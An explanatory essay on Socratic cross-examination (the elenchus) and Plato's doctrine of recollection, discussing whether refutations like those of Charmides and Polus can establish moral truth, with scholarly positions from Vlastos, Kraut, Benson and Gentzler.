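# Socratic questioning and recollection as ways of recognizing moral truth

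## What are the elenchus and the doctrine of recollection?

The elenchus is the kind of cross-examination that Socrates practises in the dialogues of the Greek philosopher Plato. He asks someone a question about how to live, such as what courage is, draws out more of that person's beliefs, and shows that they conflict with the first answer. In the *Meno*, Plato adds the doctrine of recollection, which holds that what people call learning is the recovery of something the soul already possessed. Socrates claims to teach nothing when he questions people, so Plato proposes recollection as the source of any knowledge of right and wrong they gain.

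Socrates wrote nothing. He talked about virtue in the gymnasia of Athens with anyone who was interested, charged no fee, and made enough enemies that the city executed him in 399 BC for corrupting the young. Several authors then wrote dialogues with Socrates as the main speaker, but most of what interests people about him today comes from Plato's, according to *Plato: Meno* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

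"Socrates" here means Plato's character, not the historical man. Many scholars group Plato's early dialogues together because they resemble each other in style, keep mostly to ethics and treat the soul as a single thing, whereas later works such as the *Republic* divide it into parts. Wolfsdorf, in *Socratic Philosophizing*, counts thirteen early works, among them the *Charmides*, *Crito*, *Euthyphro* and *Gorgias*. He leaves out the *Meno*, which scholars usually call "transitional" because it opens like an early dialogue and then brings in mathematics and the immortality of the soul. Ebrey (2025), in *The Meno*, doubts this label. He argues that the only evidence that Plato wrote the dialogue between the two groups is the ideas in it, and that the character of Meno can explain why the new topics come up when they do. The date matters little here, because Plato put the questioning and the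 theory of learning side by side in one work, whenever he wrote it.

The Greek word *aretê*, translated as "virtue", covers excellence of every kind, including the speed of a good horse and the sharpness of a good knife. In a person, it was the quality parents hoped to instil in their children so that they would live well and succeed. Meno is therefore close to ordinary usage when he suggests that virtue is the ability to rule over people, or treats getting rich as an example of it. Socrates uses the word more narrowly, for the ability to do what is right and resist doing wrong, which he thinks of as the health of the soul. Much of the disagreement in these conversations comes from this difference in meaning.

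### The rules of the elenchus

*Elenchus* is the Latin form of a Greek word for testing or refuting. *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives two rules for it. The interlocutor (the person who answers Socrates' questions) must answer every question according to his own beliefs, and he judges the outcome, even if there is an audience. One can add a third rule, which Socrates applies to himself in the *Crito*: follow the argument. Socrates is in prison awaiting execution, and his friend Crito has bribed the jailers so that he can escape. Socrates decides to stay. He says that he has always followed whichever argument seems best to him on reflection, that he has always concluded in this way that he must never do wrong, even in return for a wrong, and that it would be absurd to drop the principle now because his circumstances have changed.

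The first rule does most of the work. An interlocutor who has said only what he believes cannot shrug off the result as a quarrel between other people's opinions. Gregory Vlastos, whose 1983 article on the elenchus set off the modern debate, saw a double purpose in this: Socrates wants to find out how every human being ought to live, and also whether the one in front of him is living that way. In Wolfsdorf's summary, Vlastos breaks the procedure into steps:

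1. The interlocutor asserts a thesis, which Socrates thinks false.
2. Socrates gets him to agree to some further premises.
3. Socrates argues from those premises, without arguing for them.
4. The interlocutor agrees that they entail the opposite of his thesis.
5. Socrates declares the thesis false.

Not everyone accepts this description of what Socrates does. Wolfsdorf himself sees the search for definitions as largely cooperative, whereas Vlastos calls the method adversarial. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith have denied that any one thing deserves the name "the elenchus". Still, the steps fit a fair number of the arguments and make it easy to see where the problem arises.

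Socrates' favourite targets are people with a reputation for wisdom, such as the religious expert Euthyphro on piety, or the generals Laches and Nicias on courage. But he also questions old friends and young men who claim no special wisdom, as John Cooper notes in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates (469–399 BC)* (1998). Often he wants a definition. An answer to "What is courage?" has to cover every case of courage and nothing else, which most first attempts fail to do, and it should also explain what makes those cases courageous.

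The *Charmides* supplies a short example. Charmides is a teenager whom everyone praises for his temperance. (The Greek is *sôphrosynê*, which has no exact English equivalent; "self-control" and "sound-mindedness" are other attempts.) In W. R. M. Lamb's translation, in *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 12* (1927), Socrates reasons that if Charmides has this quality in him, he must have some sense of it and so be able to say what he thinks it is. Charmides hangs back at first. Then he says that temperance is doing everything in an orderly and quiet way, walking and talking included: quietness, in a word, or restraint. Socrates asks whether temperance is a fine thing. Of course it is. Is it finer, then, to write your letters quickly or quietly? Quickly, says Charmides, and he gives the same sort of answer about reading, playing the lyre, wrestling, boxing and running. Socrates moves on from the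 body to the mind, and Charmides agrees that quick learning and quick deliberation are finer than the slow kind. By now he holds three beliefs:

- Temperance is restraint.
- Temperance is always fine.
- Restraint is not always fine.

Charmides' beliefs cannot all be true. If temperance is restraint, and temperance is always fine, then restraint must always be fine too, but he has just agreed that it isn't. He concedes this and gives up the belief that temperance is restraint. After more reflection he proposes that temperance is modesty, and that definition soon fails in much the same way.

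He could have given up one of the other two claims instead. Perhaps temperance is not always fine, or perhaps restraint always is and he answered too quickly about the wrestling. The contradiction shows that at least one of the three claims is false, but not which one, which raises the question of how Socrates can claim to have disproved the definition. Vlastos called this the problem of the elenchus.

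The procedure more reliably produces *aporia*, the puzzlement of someone who finds that he cannot answer a question he thought he could. Most of the dialogues in which Socrates looks for a definition end this way, including the *Charmides*, after several more definitions and a change of interlocutor.

### The *Meno* and recollection

Meno, a rich aristocrat of about twenty from Thessaly, opens the dialogue by asking whether virtue can be taught. Socrates says that he doesn't even know what virtue is, so Meno lists a separate virtue for men, women, children, old men and slaves. Socrates objects that he asked for one virtue and got a swarm. Meno next defines virtue as the ability to rule over people, which excludes children and slaves and includes tyrants. His third definition, the ability to procure good things, works only if he adds "with justice", but justice is a part of virtue, so the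 definition is circular. Meno complains that Socrates has numbed him like a stinging fish, because he has made many good speeches about virtue but now can't say what it is. He then asks how anyone can look for a thing without knowing what it is, or know that he has found it (scholars call this Meno's paradox). Socrates answers that learning is recollection. To support this, he questions one of Meno's slaves, who has had no education, until the slave correctly solves a problem in geometry. Socrates then argues that virtue must be knowledge and therefore teachable, but goes on to argue that nobody seems to teach it, so it cannot be knowledge. Finally, he suggests that good statesmen rely on true belief, which comes to them as a gift from the gods, and he distinguishes true belief from knowledge.

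In Lamb's translation (*Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 2*, 1924), Socrates credits the doctrine of recollection to priests, priestesses and poets. He says that the soul is immortal, has been born many times, and has learned everything by seeing all things in this world and the underworld. Because all of nature is akin, he says, someone who recalls a single thing can discover the rest if he has the courage to keep searching. He expressly includes virtue among the things the soul once knew.

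It is hard to say how much of this Plato wanted his readers to believe. Later in the dialogue Socrates says he would not insist on the details, only that people are better and less lazy if they think they should search for what they don't know. Ebrey takes this remark seriously. On his reading, Meno's great weakness is that he defers to impressive people, collecting and repeating their opinions, and Socrates cares more about getting him to think for himself than about converting him to reincarnation. Ebrey also notes that Socrates never clearly explains how having known something in a former life helps anyone find it now.

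Near the end of the dialogue, Socrates contrasts knowledge with true belief. A guide who has never been to the town of Larisa but has a correct opinion about the road will get you there just as well as one who knows the way. Meno reasonably asks why anyone should then value knowledge more. Socrates answers by comparing true beliefs to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose figures were said to run away unless their owner tied them down. True beliefs do a person good while they stay, but they tend to slip away until he ties them down by working out why they are true, which turns them into knowledge. Socrates says that this tying down is recollection, and that the difference between knowledge and true belief is one of the very few things he would claim to know.

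In the *Meno*, Plato uses the word "recollection" both to explain how an ignorant person could have true beliefs available to him at all and to describe the work of turning them into knowledge. A reader who cannot believe that the soul had earlier lives can still take an interest in the second use.

### Recognition and guided agreement

That second job suggests a distinction between two ways questions can lead a person to accept a moral claim. *Recognition* is coming to accept a true claim because one sees for oneself why it is true. *Guided agreement* is assent that depends on the questioner's lead and would have gone the other way under different questions. The terms are not Plato's, but the worry behind them comes up in the *Meno*. Halfway through the geometry, Socrates insists that he is teaching the slave nothing and only asking him questions. Ebrey reports that students often refuse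 to believe this, and he grants that Socrates has arranged the questions to lead to the right answer. He defends Socrates on the grounds that the slave judges each step for himself and accepts nothing on authority.

A man borrows his neighbour's ladder, cracks a rung, and returns the ladder, thinking there is no need to mention the damage. A friend asks him who will climb the ladder next, whether that person will expect the rung to hold, and what he himself would want to know before climbing it. The man thinks about it and says he now sees that he has to tell his neighbour.

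If this is recognition, the man has grasped that his neighbour will trust his weight to that rung, and that staying silent denies the neighbour the chance to be careful. He could explain this to somebody else. He would also see that the same reason applies when he sells a car with bad brakes but not to a scratch in the ladder's paint, though there may be another reason to mention the scratch. If it is guided agreement, he says the same words because the questions led him to them and resisting would have been awkward. When another friend asks the next day whether the ladder wasn't old anyway, whether people who lend ladders don't expect some wear, and whether it is kind to upset a neighbour over a bit of wood, he agrees again and keeps quiet about the rung.

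It is hard to tell recognition from guided agreement by looking only at the first conversation. The man ought to tell his neighbour whether or not he has understood why, so guided agreement can also lead him to the right conclusion. The friend asks leading questions in both versions of the story. The man may feel that he has seen something, but people have that feeling about bad arguments too. Even holding firm against the second friend is only partial evidence of recognition. Someone whose parents drilled him to own up to damage will hold firm without being able to say what is wrong with keeping quiet, so his belief isn't recognition even though it doesn't depend on anybody's questions.

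Charmides gave his own opinions, as the rules require, and accepted the result. But in Lamb's translation, Socrates keeps pairing "quietly" with "slowly", as if they meant the same thing, and Charmides never objects, though a boy can write his letters both quickly and silently. If Socrates had asked him only about how to speak to a grieving friend, he might have concluded that restraint is always fine. Socrates himself limits his conclusion, saying that temperance cannot be quietness "by this argument at least". Charmides's answers don't show whether he saw that his definition was too crude, in which case the loose wording made no difference, or just followed the examples where they led. The same uncertainty applies to anyone who gives in to a series of questions about right and wrong and says "yes, I see".

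## Can a contradiction in someone's beliefs prove a moral claim false?

A contradiction alone cannot prove any particular moral claim false. As the case of Charmides showed, one needs a further reason to reject one of the conflicting beliefs rather than another. According to Wolfsdorf's *Socratic Philosophizing*, most scholarship on Socrates' method in the quarter-century after Vlastos's article dealt with whether Socrates had such a reason, or whether he needed one.

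### What follows from a contradiction

In Vlastos's notation, p is the interlocutor's thesis and Q is the set of premises that Socrates gets him to accept. Socrates shows that Q entails not-p, meaning that if everything in Q is true, p has to be false. It follows that p and the premises in Q are not all true, and nothing more follows. Suppose that Q consists of two premises, q and r. Then these three statements are logically equivalent:

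- If q and r are true, p is false.
- If p and r are true, q is false.
- If p and q are true, r is false.

When an interlocutor's claim p conflicts with another of his beliefs, q, Socrates usually concludes that p is false. An interlocutor who is more attached to p than to q can instead conclude that q is false, without making a logical error.

Socrates recognizes that a contradiction between two beliefs does not show which one is false. In the *Protagoras*, the sophist Protagoras agrees that each thing has only one contrary and that wisdom is distinct from temperance. These statements conflict because folly turns out to be the contrary of both wisdom and temperance, so Socrates asks him which statement they should give up. Potter (1993), in *The Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth*, quotes the passage and points out that Socrates then treats wisdom and temperance as the same thing without having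 shown that the second statement was the false one.

Probabilities help show how much a contradiction proves. If p, q and r cannot all be true, then at most two of them are, so a person's probabilities for them cannot add up to more than 2. Someone equally confident of all three can be at most two-thirds sure of each. The contradiction forces him to lower his confidence somewhere, but he can lower it equally in all three, which leaves p as probable as q or r. If he has good grounds for being 95% sure of q and 95% sure of r, however, p can have a probability of at most 10%, which is close to a disproof. If he is only 70% sure of each premise, p can still have a probability of 60%, and with three premises at 70% it can have 90%. How strongly a valid argument counts against p therefore depends on how probable its premises are and how many it needs.

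A contradiction refutes a thesis outright only if the thesis contradicts itself. Michael Forster argued in 2006 that Socrates sometimes believes he has found such a thesis. On this reading, which revives a view Richard Robinson held in 1941, the extra premises spell out what the interlocutor meant by his thesis, so he can't save it by rejecting one of them. Forster claims this only for some of the refutations. It would be a strange account of Charmides, who surely didn't mean anything about the proper speed of wrestling when he said that temperance was quietness.

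### The argument against Polus

Most of Vlastos's evidence that Socrates claims to prove things comes from the *Gorgias*, particularly from Socrates' argument with Polus, a young admirer of the orator Gorgias. Socrates maintains that doing wrong is worse for the wrongdoer than suffering wrong is for the victim. Polus thinks that suffering it is worse and that nobody seriously believes otherwise. As an editor's note to Plato's *Gorgias (excerpt)* explains, Polus already grants that injustice is morally bad, so Socrates has to show that it harms the person who commits it.

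In Lamb's translation of Plato's *Gorgias* (1925), Socrates waves away the opinion of the crowd and says that he knows how to produce one witness for his view: the man he is arguing with. He then asks which is "fouler", doing wrong or suffering it. (The Greek word also means "ugly" or "shameful".) Doing it, says Polus, but he denies that this makes it worse. So Socrates asks what makes things fine, the opposite of shameful. Polus agrees that a fine body is fine because it is useful for something or because it pleases those who look at it, and he agrees that shapes, colours, sounds, laws and studies are fine for the same sort of reason, some benefit or some pleasure. He even compliments Socrates on the definition. The shameful must then be shameful because of pain or harm, and the rest goes quickly:

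1. If one thing is more shameful than another, it is more painful, or worse, or both.
2. Doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it. **(Polus could have dropped this premise.)**
3. So doing wrong is more painful than suffering it, or worse, or both.
4. Those who do wrong are not in more pain than those who suffer it.
5. So doing wrong is worse than suffering it.

The next speaker, Callicles, complains that Polus should never have granted that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it. He says that Polus was too embarrassed to say what he really thought, and that doing wrong is more shameful only by convention, whereas suffering wrong is more shameful by nature. Roberts, in *Callicles' Critique & the Argumentative Structure of Plato's Gorgias*, shows that if the opening premise concerns what is shameful by nature, and Polus granted only that doing wrong is more shameful by convention,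 the conclusion does not follow. Roberts doubts that Polus had this distinction in mind, but nothing in the argument up to that point would have stopped him from withdrawing the premise.

Vlastos made a different objection in a 1967 article, "Was Polus Refuted?", which the blog post *Did Vlastos Refute the Refutation of Polus?* (2005) sets out step by step. "Painful" has to mean painful to someone. Socrates got his definition from things that please the people who see, hear or think about them, so the opening premise should say that shameful things are either bad or painful *to those who see, hear or think about them*. But when he applies it, he asks whether wrongdoers are in more pain than their victims, when he should have asked which of the two is more painful to witness. Polus could plausibly have answered that most people feel resentment more easily and more sharply than pity, so the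 sight of a villain doing well pains them more than the sight of an innocent person suffering. Doing wrong would then be more shameful because it is more painful to witness, so it would not also have to be worse.

Socrates could reply that he meant pain to the people involved. Then the step about who is in more pain works, but the definition loses its support, because a beautiful body is beautiful because of the pleasure it gives to others, not to its owner. Vlastos has to read something into the text, since Socrates stops saying whose pleasure he means when he turns to laws and studies, and the formula that Polus praises mentions only pleasure and good. The blog post's author believes that there is a good answer to Vlastos. But the premise is at least ambiguous, and Socrates never lets Polus choose between its meanings.

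The word "worse" causes a similar problem. A law is presumably fine because it benefits the city, whoever drafted it. By the same reasoning, doing wrong might be more shameful because it does more harm to other people. But Socrates needs it to do more harm to the wrongdoer, since he goes on to ask whether Polus would choose it for himself.

So a change to one question would have let Polus keep his thesis, which makes his assent look much like guided agreement. Vlastos called the victory hollow and thought Plato had misjudged his own scene. Others think the fallacy is deliberate. Michelle Carpenter and Ronald Polansky suggest that Socrates treats Polus unjustly by arguing unfairly, and so acts out the subject of the argument. The dissertation *Socrates and Gregory Vlastos* (1994) argues more bluntly that Socrates cheats to win people over. Either reading could be right about Plato's intentions,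 but neither makes the argument a better reason to believe its conclusion.

Even if somebody repaired the argument so that the conclusion followed, Polus would still have accepted three premises and denied what they entail. He could restore consistency by giving up any one of the premises or his denial. Roberts notes that Socrates nonetheless claims much more than an inconsistency. In Plato's text, Socrates announces that he spoke the truth when he said that nobody would choose to do wrong rather than suffer it. Polus agrees only that nobody would "by this argument at least".

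### Vlastos's solution

Vlastos thought in 1983 that he could explain this confidence. If an interlocutor withdrew a premise to save his thesis, Socrates would simply start again from some other belief that the man held, and he expected always to find one. Vlastos attributed two assumptions to him and drew a conclusion from them:

- **(A)** Anyone who has a false moral belief also has true beliefs that entail its negation.
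- **(B)** Socrates' moral beliefs are consistent.
- **(C)** So Socrates' moral beliefs are all true.

Socrates never states (A), but he talks as if he believed something like it. He tells Polus that the two of them and everybody else believe that doing wrong is worse than suffering it, which Polus denies. He later warns Callicles that unless Callicles can refute this claim, he will disagree with himself for the rest of his life. Socrates seems to think that these men already hold beliefs that commit them to his conclusion, but haven't noticed that they do.

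(C) is meant to follow from (A) and (B). Suppose Socrates has a false moral belief. By (A), he also has true beliefs that entail its negation, so his beliefs contradict each other. But by (B), his beliefs are consistent, so he has no false moral beliefs. If (C) holds, the problem of the elenchus appears to be solved, because Socrates believes the premises himself, so they are true, and whatever contradicts them is false.

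Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith found a gap in this the following year. (A) says that the person has true beliefs that entail the negation of the false one, but it does not say that they are all *moral* beliefs. (B), on the other hand, says only that Socrates' moral beliefs are consistent with one another. Imagine a mother who believes these three things about a bottle of syrup:

- It is right to give the child this syrup.
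- It is wrong to give a child poison.
- This syrup is poison.

She read the last of these on a label years ago and has not thought of it since. Her belief that it is right to give the child the syrup is false, and her other two beliefs are true and entail that it is false, as (A) requires. Her two moral beliefs are consistent, as (B) requires, but one of them is false. So (A) and (B) can both be true of someone when (C) is not.

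There are two obvious repairs. One could strengthen (A) so that the true beliefs that expose a false moral belief are always moral ones. But this doesn't fit Socrates' practice, because he often relies on non-moral premises in his refutations. Or one could strengthen (B) so that it also covers every non-moral belief he ever uses in an argument. Then the inference works, but Brickhouse and Smith see no evidence that Socrates claimed this, and they think it would be wildly unrealistic for him to suppose that questioning had made so many beliefs consistent. Polansky is less troubled, because Socrates could point out that his beliefs had stayed consistent through a great many arguments. That is some evidence, but people usually find a contradiction only when they happen to ask the question that exposes it, so the mother could go for years without finding one.

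Polansky objects more simply that even if (C) is true, it guarantees the truth only of Socrates' moral beliefs, and his premises aren't all moral. The premise that wrongdoers are in no more pain than their victims is a claim about psychology. (C) doesn't guarantee that this claim is true or that it is the one Socrates' argument needs. Vlastos himself had found the argument's fault in this step sixteen years earlier.

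Why anyone should believe (A) matters more than the gap in the inference. Vlastos answered that (A) had proved true in Socrates' experience, because whenever people held a false moral belief, he had managed to bring out other beliefs of theirs that contradicted it. But to count a conversation as evidence for (A), Socrates would have to know that the belief he attacked was false and that the ones he used against it were true. He can't learn this from the elenchus, which reveals only that the beliefs conflict. Brickhouse and Smith made this objection, as did Richard Kraut, who added that Socrates would have to be able to recognize true beliefs before he could believe (A). Brown, in *Socratic Methods*, argues that Socrates could be an expert at examining people on a subject without being an expert on the subject itself. If so, his skill at finding contradictions would not show him which beliefs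 are true.

Socrates could learn from experience that people tend to end up agreeing with him. Kraut thinks this adequately explains Socrates' confidence, since people's moral beliefs are fairly fixed and Socrates had learned which ones they would not give up. But people also hold on to mistaken beliefs, so their refusal to give up a belief doesn't show that it is true.

Potter raises a further difficulty. Suppose that someone has a false belief, and that only one of his true beliefs contradicts it. He discovers the clash, doesn't know which of the two is wrong, and throws out the true one. Now he has a false belief and nothing to expose it with, so (A) no longer holds of him. This could happen in any conversation with Socrates. To rule it out, one would have to suppose that people cannot get rid of certain true moral beliefs however hard they try, and it takes an argument to show that anyone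 has beliefs like that. (The philosopher Donald Davidson later defended (A) with a general theory of what it is to have beliefs.)

Callicles refuses a premise, as Polus might have done, so we can see how Socrates responds. According to Roberts, Socrates first tries to show directly that doing wrong is more shameful by nature as well as by convention. This fails, because Callicles protests that Socrates has misunderstood him. Socrates then turns to Callicles' views on temperance and the good life, which Roberts sees as the foundation of his objection. This roughly fits (A), since Socrates does find other beliefs to work with. But these are only more premises that Callicles might reject, and Socrates cannot have an endless supply. As Kraut says, it would be arrogant of Socrates to think that he could always produce another argument, however often his interlocutor made him start again.

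### Whether the premises need a guarantee

Kraut's main reply, published in the same volume as Vlastos's article, was that Socrates doesn't need (A) and (B). Every argument has premises that nobody has argued for, because an argument for them would have premises of its own. If that prevented an argument from being a proof, there would be no proofs. Socrates thinks he has proved something because he thinks his premises are true, and many of them are plausible as they stand, such as the premise that doing well and doing badly are opposites. He can defend a premise if someone gives a good reason to doubt it. By 2002, Brickhouse and Smith had come to agree. They say that what Vlastos called the problem of the elenchus is the ordinary question of how anybody secures the premises of any argument.

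In reply, Vlastos conceded that no dialogue except the *Gorgias* contains evidence for (A). He now said that in the dialogues Plato wrote before it, Socrates argues much as other philosophers do, choosing premises so reasonable and so firmly held by the other person that he is unlikely to take them back. On his account, Plato then began to worry about what justified this procedure and attributed (A) to Socrates in the *Gorgias* as a defence. Plato soon saw that no amount of experience could support (A) and dropped it. He returned to the method in the *Meno*, this time using recollection to justify it.

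Kraut is right that a premise can help refute a thesis without being argued for itself. But it has to be more credible than the thesis, and premises that are "plausible at face value" vary widely in credibility. Almost everyone would find the claim that doing well and doing badly are opposites more credible than most moral theories. The claim that whatever is more shameful must be more painful or worse is a philosophical one that Polus first heard a few minutes earlier. It isn't clearly more credible than his conviction that victims come off worse than the people who wrong them, which he has presumably held all his life. So Kraut's reply defends some of Socrates' arguments but not others, and one has to examine the premises of each.

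Polansky suggests that the extra credibility comes from Socrates' reliance on common opinions, or on the opinions of the wise. He can cite the historian Xenophon, who also knew Socrates and reports that he argued from what people most generally accepted. Vlastos had objected that nobody could get from common opinions to conclusions as uncommon as Socrates'. Polansky answers that ordinary premises can have very surprising consequences, and gives the refutation of Polus as an example. The text supports Polansky. Although Socrates may dismiss the crowd, he remarks during the argument that most people agree that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it.

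This explains how Socrates gets his premises accepted. It does less to show that the thesis is the false one, because the thesis is a common opinion too. Polus has just said that nobody in the world disagrees with it. If common belief counts in favour of a premise, it must also count in favour of the thesis. Alejandro Santana has more recently proposed that the premises carry more weight because Socrates and the interlocutor both accept them, while only the interlocutor accepts the thesis. This proposal has a similar weakness, because it settles the matter by a vote of two to one, and Socrates has little regard for deciding questions by vote.

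Polansky also questions Vlastos's description of the elenchus as a search for moral truth. If Socrates already believes the premises, and they entail the conclusion, he is confirming a view or passing it on rather than discovering one. Polansky adds that Socrates' central doctrines, such as the importance of caring for the soul above the body, never rest on a single refutation and could not. The point about discovery is a little too strong, since people do learn by working out what their beliefs imply. But it fits the conversation with Polus, where Socrates knows the conclusion before he asks the first question.

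Hugh Benson rejects the assumption, shared by all these proposals, that the elenchus can establish that a moral thesis is false. In 1987 he called readings that accept this *constructivist*. He prefers a *non-constructivist* reading, on which the elenchus can only expose an inconsistency in the interlocutor's beliefs, and thereby his ignorance. His original argument was that the interlocutor must both believe the thesis and see that the argument against it is sound, so he can end up persuaded only that he believes both the thesis and its negation. That conclusion doesn't seem to follow, because he must believe the thesis when the questioning starts but could change his mind before it ends.

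*Socratic Method* (Benson, 2009) has a better argument. Socrates requires only that the interlocutor believe a premise. In the *Laches*, for example, he will use the claim that an unskilled man who dives into a well is braver than a skilled one only if Laches believes it, regardless of whether it is true or sensible people would agree. But Socrates also requires the interlocutor to sincerely believe his thesis. Socrates therefore treats the thesis and the premises as equally credible, so he has no grounds for concluding that the thesis is the false one.

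Benson recognizes that the case of Polus complicates this. Socrates says Polus believes that doing wrong is worse than suffering it, even though Polus says the opposite. Benson takes Socrates to mean that the belief follows from others that Polus admits to. But Socrates doesn't use this hidden belief as a premise, since he would then need no argument to reach a contradiction. So Benson amends the requirement to say that the interlocutor has to recognize that he believes the premise. Benson also accepts that people hold some beliefs more firmly than others. Charmides was surely less attached to his third definition, which he had heard from someone else, than to his first. Benson replies that Socrates never treats firmness as a sign of truth. He would be unwise to, since a firmly held belief can be wrong. Brickhouse and Smith think that people under questioning usually drop the belief they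 hold less deeply, and they point out that someone whose deeper beliefs were wrong could come away more immoral than before.

Benson is right about the rules of the elenchus, but it doesn't follow that every premise is only as credible as the thesis. Socrates may require only that Laches believe a premise, but the premise may still be much better supported than what Laches says about courage, and readers of the dialogue can check whether it is. Benson's reading also has trouble with the *Gorgias*, where Socrates tells Polus that he has shown the truth. Benson replies that the *Gorgias* is not typical, and that Socrates defends a thesis of his own there instead of testing someone's claim to knowledge. This is reasonable, but it means that Benson's reading has the least support in the dialogue where Socrates makes his boldest claims.

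### What one refutation can establish

Even on Benson's reading, the interlocutor learns something. If his beliefs about courage contradict each other, at least one of them is false, so he doesn't know everything he thought he knew about courage. Benson also attributes to Socrates the assumption that anyone who really knows a subject has consistent beliefs about it, so the interlocutor must lack that knowledge. He and Socrates can reach this conclusion without deciding which belief is false. It is a serious result for someone with a reputation for wisdom, and it doesn't depend on (A), (B) or (C).

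A contradiction justifies concluding that the thesis is false only if the premises used against it are more credible than the thesis, for some reason besides the interlocutor's agreement. Don Adams argued in 1998 that Socrates often supplies such reasons within the conversation. When Socrates questions Charmides, for example, he supports the premise that restraint is not always fine by going through one activity after another, each of which is evidence for it. On this view, Socrates draws a definite conclusion but remains willing to reconsider it. At the end of the *Crito*, he says that further argument will be useless but invites Crito to speak if he has something to add. A single refutation can similarly make a claim improbable. How improbable depends on the evidence for the premises. Whether Socrates could establish more over many conversations is a separate question.

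By this standard, Charmides had fairly good but not conclusive reason to give up his definition. If temperance is always fine, one clear case of restraint that is not fine refutes the definition. Charmides had agreed to several of Socrates' cases. Some of them depended on treating "quiet" as if it meant "slow", but Socrates could have found others that didn't, such as keeping quiet when a friend is about to step off a ledge. Polus was in a different position. The most doubtful of his four inconsistent claims was the one he had just learned from Socrates, that a thing can be more shameful only by being more painful or worse. To become consistent again, he should have questioned that claim first, before giving up his belief that it is worse to suffer wrong than to do it.

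## Did Socrates' questions lead to moral knowledge or only to puzzlement?

Socrates' questions could benefit someone by removing unwarranted confidence, giving him better grounds for a moral belief, or giving him moral knowledge. Plato's dialogues contain several clear cases of lost confidence and a few arguable cases of better-supported belief. Socrates often suggests that a person must be able to say what a virtue is before he can know anything about it. By that standard, nobody in the early dialogues gains moral knowledge, so whether the questions led to any depends largely on whether the standard is reasonable.

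### How the searches end

In five of the early dialogues, Socrates looks for a definition and doesn't find one. He asks about piety in the *Euthyphro*, courage in the *Laches*, temperance in the *Charmides*, friendship in the *Lysis*, and "the fine" (a Greek term for both beauty and moral excellence) in the *Hippias Major*. In *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, Wolfsdorf counts twenty-five definitions that the speakers propose and test in six works: the same dialogues without the *Lysis*, plus the *Meno* and the first book of the *Republic*. Socrates still treats the question as open at the end of each.

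Several of the searches for a definition fail in a similar way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the *Euthyphro* ends in an impasse because Socrates can't find an adequate difference between piety and justice. In the *Laches*, the general Nicias defines courage as knowledge of what is and isn't to be feared, and Socrates objects that this doesn't distinguish courage from the other virtues. But in the *Protagoras*, Socrates himself defines courage in almost the same words and argues that the virtues are in some sense one. If they are, no definition could separate courage from the rest, and the failure in the *Laches* is a clue to their unity. A reader who compares the two dialogues can notice this, but Socrates tells Nicias only that they have not discovered what courage is.

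According to Gentzler's *Recollection and "The Problem of the Socratic Elenchus"*, George Grote, the nineteenth-century historian of Greece, called Socrates' questioning merely "the negative arm of philosophy". Grote thought it could test and refute beliefs but could not supply justified ones to replace them, so it left people painfully aware of their ignorance. Yet Socrates says he is inquiring and hopes to find the truth. Richard Robinson took these remarks to be ironic, but Benson, whose view of what the questioning can do is close to Grote's, takes them as sincere.

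### Progress in the *Hippias Major*

Gentzler points out that several conversations continue after the interlocutor has failed. Euthyphro and the sophist Hippias both run out of answers, and each time Socrates offers his own suggestion and proposes that they examine it. If he wanted only to show these men their ignorance, he would have no obvious reason to continue.

Hippias has already proposed that the fine is gold, because gold makes things look fine. But gold improves only the things it suits, so Socrates suggests that the fine is the *seemly*. Hippias likes this at once. Socrates has doubts, and they find that seemliness makes a thing appear fine, whereas a thing can be fine without appearing so.

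Next Socrates notices that nobody calls eyes fine if they can't see, and suggests that the fine is the *useful*. This accounts for many things, including bodies, animals, tools, laws and ways of life, and it explains why Hippias admires political skill and Socrates admires wisdom. But people can also use things for bad ends, so Hippias amends the proposal to say that the fine is what is useful for producing good. Socrates agrees that they had meant this all along, but objects that if the fine produces the good as a father produces a son, the two are distinct, which makes it hard to explain how the fine could itself be good.

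Finally Socrates proposes that the fine is what is pleasant to see or hear. He leaves out the pleasures of food, drink and sex because he and Hippias don't want to call them fine. This restriction fails because the pleasures of sight and hearing have nothing in common that would make them fine and the other pleasures not. Socrates imagines a critic who tells them that they are ashamed to call the other pleasures fine only because most people don't, and that the question was what is fine, not what people think is fine. Hippias loses patience with this "picking and whittling at words", and the search stops.

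Gentzler sees a great deal of progress here, since each proposal keeps what worked in the one before and is meant to repair what didn't. On her account, all that is missing by the end is a distinction between what is good in itself and what is good as a means, and a willingness to admit that no pleasure is bad in itself. She finds solutions along these lines in the *Protagoras* and the *Symposium*.

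Benson has a partial reply. He observes that one failed argument may show Socrates that a man is ignorant but will seldom convince the man of it, so Socrates has to go on. Hippias, for example, never admits that he is ignorant. But this explains only why Socrates continues, whereas Gentzler can also explain why Socrates keeps the good part of each failed proposal.

It is less clear that the proposals get closer to the truth. They come to fit more of the judgements that Socrates and Hippias already make, but those judgements may be mistaken. Gentzler recognizes that a person can easily be consistent by holding few opinions, even if all of them are false. She therefore takes Socrates to want beliefs that also cover a wide range of cases and include principles that explain them. She compares this to what the philosopher John Rawls called "reflective equilibrium", in which someone adjusts his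 principles and his judgements about cases until they agree. Critics of such methods object that people who start from different judgements could reach different coherent results. Gentzler grants that Socrates never explains in the early dialogues why his method should lead to the truth, and she thinks Plato proposed recollection as the explanation.

The exchange with Hippias is still a fair example of better-supported belief. Anyone who follows it has a reason, perhaps a new one, to deny that being fine is just a matter of appearance, and knows what an adequate definition would have to explain. Socrates gains more from this than Hippias, who contributes one useful amendment and then gives up.

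### What Socrates says he knows

Socrates never quite says that he knows nothing, though he is famous for saying it. Lesher (1987), in *Socrates' Disavowal of Knowledge*, finds nine places in the *Apology*, Plato's version of Socrates' defence speech, where Socrates claims to know something. Some of these claims are trivial, such as that he is making himself unpopular, but in one he says he knows that it is bad and shameful to do wrong and to disobey one's superior, whether god or man. Shortly afterwards he tells the jury that he would not give up philosophy in exchange for an acquittal.

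In the *Crito*, Socrates is just as firm that one must never do wrong, even in return for a wrong, though he doesn't claim to *know* it. The strangest case is the *Gorgias*. After arguing that doing wrong is worse than suffering it, Socrates tells Callicles that arguments of iron and adamant (a legendary, unbreakable material) hold his conclusions in place. He immediately adds that he does not know how these things are, but that he has never met anyone who could deny them without looking ridiculous.

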